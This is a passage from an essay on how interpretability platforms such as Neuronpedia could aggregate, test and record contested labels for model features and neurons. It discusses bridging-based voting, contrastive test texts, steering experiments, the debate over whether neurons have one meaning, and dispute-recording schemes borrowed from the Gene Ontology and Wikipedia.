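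For example, suppose 80 of a note's 100 raters belong to one camp and call it helpful, while the 20 in the other camp call it unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.8. A second note averages 0.7 in both camps. An ordinary vote would rank the first note higher. The formula attributes most of the first note's support to viewpoint and gives it a level of about 0.5, halfway between the two camps' averages, so the second note ranks higher.

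To appear publicly, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and a position close enough to the middle, and must pass some further checks. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the first condition is also a demand for volume. The fitting procedure pulls iₙ towards zero, with the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note:

iₙ = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is the average part of a rating that the rater's generosity and viewpoint don't explain. A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach the threshold, and one with an r of 0.5 needs 36. Few feature labels are likely to get that many ratings.

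Even a platform as large as X often has too few ratings, and it publishes only about 9% of notes. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that had passed every other test in the basic model, and a third of these would also reach the threshold if they received more ratings of the same quality. Many never will, since 44% of those old enough to have a complete record received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

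Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X has already published. Many notes would be published sooner under this rule, but a note would still need the equivalent of about eight typical ratings. The rule also requires a long record of past decisions, which no feature platform has.

Small communities have the most difficulty getting notes published. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings, about 91 per note on average, after removing notes with fewer than five. X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.85% overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings per note raised the Greek figure to 11.68%, so the shortfall came from a lack of raters rather than from the rule treating Greek notes differently.

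Even with enough votes, the rule is useful only if annotators form camps, as raters on X clearly do. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) compared 78 million pairs of raters and found two separate peaks in how similarly they rated. Nobody has published such an analysis for people who label features, and Neuronpedia's votes are probably too sparse for one. People on the political left and right have no obvious reason to disagree about a feature for coloured cats. Without camps, the positions on the line would all be close to zero, and the rule would amount to an average rating with a high minimum number of votes.

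Some lasting divisions are plausible, though. One group may prefer labels that describe what activates a feature, and another may prefer labels that describe its effect on the output. Some people may also like short, broad labels while others insist on exact ones. These would be two separate disagreements, and the Community Notes formula can represent only one. On X, Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, the share that X published fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as disagreement along this second division increased. Some of those notes may have been less helpful, but a formula that represents only one division cannot record that people on one side of the second supported them.

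Annotators' political views could affect how they label a small number of features. If one annotator labels a feature "hate speech" and another labels it "criticism of immigration", part of their disagreement may be political, and a wording that both accept would be useful to more readers.

Even without such camps, feature platforms could borrow the idea that agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from sources that usually differ. A label that a person and a language model both accept is better supported than one accepted by two copies of the same model. Differences in the evidence people see may be even more useful. Bolukbasi and colleagues' neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text, so people who saw only one collection would have disagreed with people who saw only another, whatever their opinions. A platform could create this division deliberately by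 showing two groups of visitors passages from different sources, and then give priority to labels that both groups accept.

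## Testing rival labels on the model, and recording what stays contested

Annotators can settle many disputes over labels without a vote, because anyone can run the model on new text and see how strongly the feature activates. They have to choose the text carefully, because most passages that fit one of two rival labels also fit the other and so can't show which label is right.

### Texts that separate two labels

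A fair test of two labels has five steps:

1. Agree on the activation that will count as "active".
2. Write texts for which the labels make different predictions, along with some for which they agree.
3. Run the model on each text and record the feature's activations.
4. Count how often each label predicted the result.
5. Repeat the test on fresh text, especially if anyone has reworded a label to fit the first results.

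The two labels for the cat feature make different predictions whenever a cat appears without a colour. Models such as GPT-2 and Llama read from left to right, so the activation on "cat" can depend only on that word and the ones before it. The texts therefore have to differ before "cat", as "the black cat slept" and "the hungry cat slept" do. In this invented example, the annotators write ten texts of each kind:

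| Kind of text | "the word 'cat'" predicts | "cat with a color before it" predicts | Texts that activated the feature (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The black cat slept" | Active | Active | 9 of 10 |
| "The cat slept" | Active | Inactive | 1 of 10 |
| "The hungry cat slept" | Active | Inactive | 2 of 10 |
| "The black dog slept" | Inactive | Inactive | 1 of 10 |

The shorter label is correct for 21 of the 40 texts and the longer one for 35. On the 20 texts where they disagree, the longer label is correct 17 times. The dog texts don't distinguish between these two labels, but they could have shown that both were wrong. If most of the texts with black dogs had activated the feature, "animal with a color before it" would have been worth testing.

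A few well-chosen texts can be enough to decide between two labels. Suppose each text gives the result the true label predicts 90% of the time, and the two labels start out equally likely. Three texts all favouring the longer label then raise its odds to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. This assumes that one of the two labels is true and that the texts are independent, since three versions of the same sentence would be much weaker evidence.

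Testing on fresh text protects against labels that fit only the first results. If the one coloured cat that failed to activate the feature was ginger, an annotator might change the label to "cat with a color before it, except ginger". The new label would fit all ten texts, but only new sentences about ginger cats could show whether the exception is real.

Liu and colleagues built a similar test into the agent that they describe in *From Input to Output*. For each label, a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature and some near misses that should not. The agent then measures coverage, the share of the first group that activates the feature, and rejection, the share of the near misses that doesn't. It combines them as

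score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

which is low if either number is low. In the cat example, "the word 'cat'" has a coverage of 12/30, a rejection of 9/10 and a score of 0.55. The longer label has a coverage of 9/10, a rejection of 26/30 and a score of 0.88. Only the longer label would pass, because Liu and colleagues require both numbers to reach 0.8.

The agent uses its failures to revise the label, for up to ten rounds. On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, labels it first drafted from Neuronpedia's passages improved from 82.1% to 91.4%. Labels it drafted without any passages, by putting words from the model's vocabulary into short templates such as "The cat", improved from 72.7% to 88.5%. But the same language model did both the labelling and most of the evaluation, so it could have missed the same possibility in both. This is a good reason for people to write some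 of the test texts.

The result can also depend on the threshold. If the feature has an activation of 10 on coloured cats and 3 on other cats, "the word 'cat'" is a fair label at a threshold of 2 and a poor one at a threshold of 5. Annotators should therefore publish the activations as well as the number of correct predictions.

Feature 129409 of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, listed on Neuronpedia, would suit this kind of test. Two language models labelled it, one of them at a user's request. One label is "John", and the other describes the name "John" in a list of proper names, including close variants such as "Johnson". "John went home" fits only the first label, and "Smith, Johnson and Lee" fits only the second, unless a reader takes "John" to include "Johnson". A visitor to the site could try both phrases in a minute or two.

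### Testing what a feature does to the output

A claim about a feature's effect needs a different experiment. The annotator runs the model three times on a prompt where the feature is active, once normally, once with the feature amplified and once with it switched off, then compares the words the model is likely to write next. Repeating this with an unrelated feature helps to show how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the model.

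Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that activates on "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely". One annotator could label it "cats" and another "affectionate words", and both would be right. Their agent scores an effect label by the share of the increase in word scores that the label covers, minus a penalty for including words that the feature suppresses. The pass mark is 0.5. Suppose that amplifying the feature raises the model's scores for "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers its score for "fierce" by 3. "Affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. "Adjectives for animals" covers the same 5 points but also includes "fierce", so it scores 5/6 − 3/6, or 0.33.

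Effect labels seem harder to get right than trigger labels. The agent's effect labels averaged 66.7% on this measure, and those from an earlier method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged 27.8%.

Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" to the output. The automated description by Choi and colleagues covers only when the neuron activates, so an annotator who proposed "adds the name John" would not be contradicting it. A page may need both kinds of label, because a vote between them would discard useful information whichever won.

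An effect label also has to account for the sign of the activation. A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the model's internal activity. In this neuron, the gate lets only negative activations through, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of w. An annotator who looked up the words that w promotes without checking the sign would get the effect backwards.

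Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons for safety work by both their triggers and their effects. These neurons were generally better at finding harmful text than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results show that combined information about triggers and effects is useful, but not how much the effect labels contributed.

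### What settles each kind of disagreement

Annotators can save time by working out what kind of disagreement they have before they write any texts.

| Disagreement | Example | What settles it | What the page should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| How broad the label should be | "the word 'cat'" or "cat with a color before it" | Texts that fit only one label | The label that predicts better |
| Trigger or effect | "cats" or "affectionate words" | Separate tests of activation and output | One label of each kind |
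| One meaning or several | "bananas" or "cherries" | Texts about each, and about anything they have in common | A label for each meaning |
| Wording | "misspellings" or "spelling mistakes" | No test, because the predictions are the same | The wording that readers prefer |
| Whether there is a pattern | Any label, or none | Repeated failure on fresh text | A note that nobody has found a pattern |

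If a feature activates on both bananas and cherries, the next texts to test should be about apples and pears. If it activates on those too, that would support the single label "fruit", and if it doesn't, that would support separate labels for bananas and cherries. The shared cause may be less obvious. A neuron in an early image model seemed to respond to both cats and cars, but Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. Pictures of V shapes without a cat or a car would test this.

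When no broader label works, keeping the meanings separate is better than joining them in one long sentence. A player of Neuronpedia's labelling game suggested dividing them with a vertical bar, as in "the letter c in the middle of a word | names of towns near Berlin". Annotators can then test each part on its own and correct one without changing the other.

Language models can do much of this splitting. In *NeuronScope*, Liu and colleagues had agents break a rough description into separate conditions, group those with similar meanings, and revise each group's label against the neuron's activations. The revisions raised the average correlation between predicted and true activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, but they didn't change the number of meanings, which the agents had already set when they grouped the conditions. If the agents had put "causes" and "consequences" in one group instead of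 two, the neuron would have had one fewer meaning.

### Does a neuron have one main meaning?

If most neurons have one main meaning, a platform can reasonably ask annotators for a single label per neuron. Researchers argued in late 2026 about whether most neurons do. Part of the argument was about superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly independent directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to unrelated things. An annotator needs two labels for a neuron that responds to two unrelated things, whatever the cause.

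Cammarata argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that begin with one meaning and extend it to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The essay estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as one thing and how far one looks into the weaker activations. For example, one neuron's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, but its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines.

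Even if the estimate is right, many neurons need more than one label, because a neuron with one job at each pole has two jobs. If the same shares held for the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, about 18,000 to 37,000 poles would have no satisfactory label.

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues studied another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier parts of the model cause a neuron to activate and which later parts use its output, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would suit most readers, but not someone looking for neurons involved in weather. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

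They also tested their descriptions inside the model. They switched a neuron off, had a language model predict its strong activations from the description, and put the predicted values back. This repaired 73% as much damage as accurate values could have. Annotators could run the same test on rival labels and prefer the one whose predictions repair more damage.

Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs instead, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence for asking for a single effect label, at least for each pole. It is much weaker evidence for asking for a single trigger label, because the "John" neuron has one effect but activates in texts about both password cracking and the Bible.

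Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found support for both sides in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate one layer of a model using few active features, and tested how easily a judge could tell the passages that activate a neuron or feature from other passages. On top activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the passages came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores, and the neurons' activations formed several coherent groups. A label can therefore describe a neuron's top activations accurately but miss most of what the neuron responds to more weakly.

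How much this matters depends on how the label is used. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's experts, the sub-networks that share its work, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Someone explaining the model's output could often ignore the weak activations, but someone using a neuron as a detector needs to know how low its activation can go before the label becomes unreliable.

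inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of measurement on 23 models, asking how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has far more neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Particular behaviours can depend on far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour.

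inneratom-ai's post shows that a full account of one prediction by a large model may involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a perfect label. Despite its title, the post doesn't show that neurons have several meanings, because the experiment used no labels. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim in a later study.

The post raises one problem for labels in models with experts, where a component called the router selects which experts process each token. In two such models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router's sorting of tokens. A neuron might seem to respond only to chemistry because its expert receives little else. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this happens in the model that Goodfire tested, and thinks it may not. Annotators who test a neuron in one of these models should also check that the router sends their text to the neuron's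 expert, since the neuron can't activate otherwise.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a broader objection, that Goodfire's conclusions depend on which texts it used. The post asks for tests on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues' neuron 221, whose apparent meaning changed from one collection of text to the next, is a good reason to take this seriously. Annotators could add a few such texts to any test between rival labels.

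Other critics thought people were reading too much into the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Hilton's figure is about understanding whole models, which would remain very difficult even if 90% of poles had one main job.

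Evidence from older models is harder to apply. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's argument that early image models are messy partly because of design problems that later models avoid.

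*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect neurons to be simpler than other parts of a model. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but thinks superposition would cause too much interference among neurons. If this is right, findings about neurons may not apply to directions in the residual stream, where many of Neuronpedia's SAEs are used to find features.

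None of these results justifies a rule of exactly one label per neuron, and Goodfire's researchers don't propose one. A platform could reasonably ask annotators for one main trigger label for each pole, along with the range of activations the label covers. It should also let them add an effect label and any further meanings.

### Recording what remains contested

Some disagreements will survive testing. Two annotators may know exactly when a feature activates but still disagree about whether that amounts to one meaning or two. Far more often, nobody will have run a test. A platform can deal with both by keeping the rival labels, each with its author, date and evidence. The cat feature's record might look like this:

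| Label | Describes | Author and date (invented) | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat with a color before it" | Trigger | Volunteer, December 2026 | Right on 35 of 40 texts | Default |
| "the word 'cat'" | Trigger | Language model, May 2024 | Right on 21 of 40 texts | Rejected as too broad |
| "affectionate words" | Effect | Volunteer, December 2026 | Raised "cute" on 8 of 10 prompts | Accepted |
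| "animal with a color before it, usually a cat" | Trigger | Volunteer, December 2026 | One black dog out of ten | Open |

Neuronpedia already shows the method and model behind each automated label, but it doesn't show test texts. A visitor to feature 43679 would need them to choose between its labels about public ownership and form fields. A trained model and its SAE don't change, so anyone who repeats a test years later should get the same activations.

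The "polysemantic mess" button that Nanda suggested for the labelling game would take much less effort. It would warn readers not to trust a neat label, and would give volunteers something useful to do with a feature they can't label. But people might press it for a feature with two clear meanings, for one with no pattern, or because they had given up. Separate buttons for "several meanings" and "no pattern found" would be more informative. The marks should also have dates, because researchers with better tools may be able to interpret a neuron that looked like a mess in 2023.

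#### Evidence codes and negative findings

Biologists have a more detailed system in the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. Curators give each annotation a code for the type of evidence that supports it. For example, IDA means that someone inferred the function from a direct experiment, and IEA means that software assigned it automatically. The codes don't show how good the evidence is, since an experiment can be badly done. A feature platform could start with four codes: top activations only, tests on new text, tests of the output, and a label copied from a similar feature.

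Gene Ontology curators can also record that a gene does not have a function, by adding the qualifier "NOT". They use it mainly where readers would otherwise expect the function, for instance because a closely related gene has it. Features need a similar record of rejected labels, because language models will keep proposing "the word 'cat'" from the same top activations, and without that record volunteers would have to reject it each time.

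A negative label needs careful wording, though. In the Gene Ontology, a gene that lacks a general function also lacks every more specific version of it. For a feature, "NOT the word 'cat'" could mean that it never responds to the word, or only that it doesn't respond to every use of it, in which case it might still respond to "black cat". The platform should therefore attach the rejection to the prediction that failed, for example as "inactive on 'the cat slept'".

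The Gene Ontology has another code, ND, for genes that a curator has investigated without finding any relevant data. If a gene has no annotations at all, it may be that nobody has looked at it. The same distinction would help on Neuronpedia, where an empty comment section could mean either that visitors had no objection to the label or that nobody has visited the page.

#### Wikipedia's rules for disputes

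Wikipedia's editors have long dealt with disagreements that no measurement can settle. Under their neutrality policy, they should describe the significant published views in proportion to their support in reliable sources, instead of choosing a winner. They should decide by discussing reasons, not by counting votes. Two editors who can't agree can ask for a third opinion, or invite a wider group through a "request for comment". Meanwhile, editors can put a notice on the article to warn readers of the dispute.

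The third opinion would suit a feature platform best, because it needs only one more person. Wikipedia's reliance on published sources would suit it less well. Wikipedia forbids original research, so an editor can't settle an argument there by citing their own experiment, which is usually the quickest way to settle one about a feature. The platform should use discussion for questions of wording and definition, and ask for test texts when people disagree about activations.

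#### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think platforms should keep annotators' disagreements even after choosing a label. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the assumptions that every item has one correct annotation and that disagreement is a sign of poor work. In their experiments, crowd workers marked medical relationships in sentences, and disagreement often pointed to an ambiguous sentence or overlapping categories.

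The same method could help locate the source of a dispute about features. If many people disagree about one feature but agree about others, the feature is probably unclear. If one person disagrees with everyone about most features, that person may be careless or may have noticed something the others missed. If people keep confusing "lists" with "recommendations" across many features, the platform needs clearer definitions. The platform can make these comparisons only if it keeps each person's answer.

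Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, also argues for keeping individual answers, because people can have good reasons to label the same item differently. Plank distinguishes this variation from mistakes, which is especially important for features because many disagreements about them are mistakes that a test could expose. If seven people choose "the word 'cat'" and three choose the longer label, publishing only "70% to 30%" would make a factual question look like a matter of taste. The platform should test the labels first, then keep the split with the results.

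### The need for a default label

The main objection to keeping several labels is practical. A circuit diagram may have room for only three words beside each feature, and a program that downloads 100,000 labels can't use the discussion behind each one. Most readers also want to know what a feature does without studying the argument over its label. If the platform doesn't choose a default, everyone who makes a diagram or program will choose their own, perhaps by taking whichever label comes first.

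A platform can show one label by default and still keep the alternatives. The default could be the label that has done best in tests on fresh text, with a small mark if the feature is contested and a link to the full record. If nobody has run a test, the mark should show that. The default could also depend on the task, with trigger labels for people building detectors and effect labels for people steering a model.

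Search could cover every label, not only the default. A search for "John" would then find neuron 2760 through its effect, even if the neuron's page showed only the trigger. Rejected labels would produce irrelevant results, so search should leave them out unless the user asks for them. Untested labels are harder to handle. For example, including both labels for feature 43679 would bring it up in two unrelated searches, and at least one of those results might be wrong. A warning beside the result would let the reader decide whether to check.

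Programs are more likely to lose the warning, because whoever writes them may download only the label. The platform could reduce this risk by including the status in the exported label, as in "public ownership (contested)". This would be clumsy in a diagram, but people would have to notice the word before they could choose to remove it.
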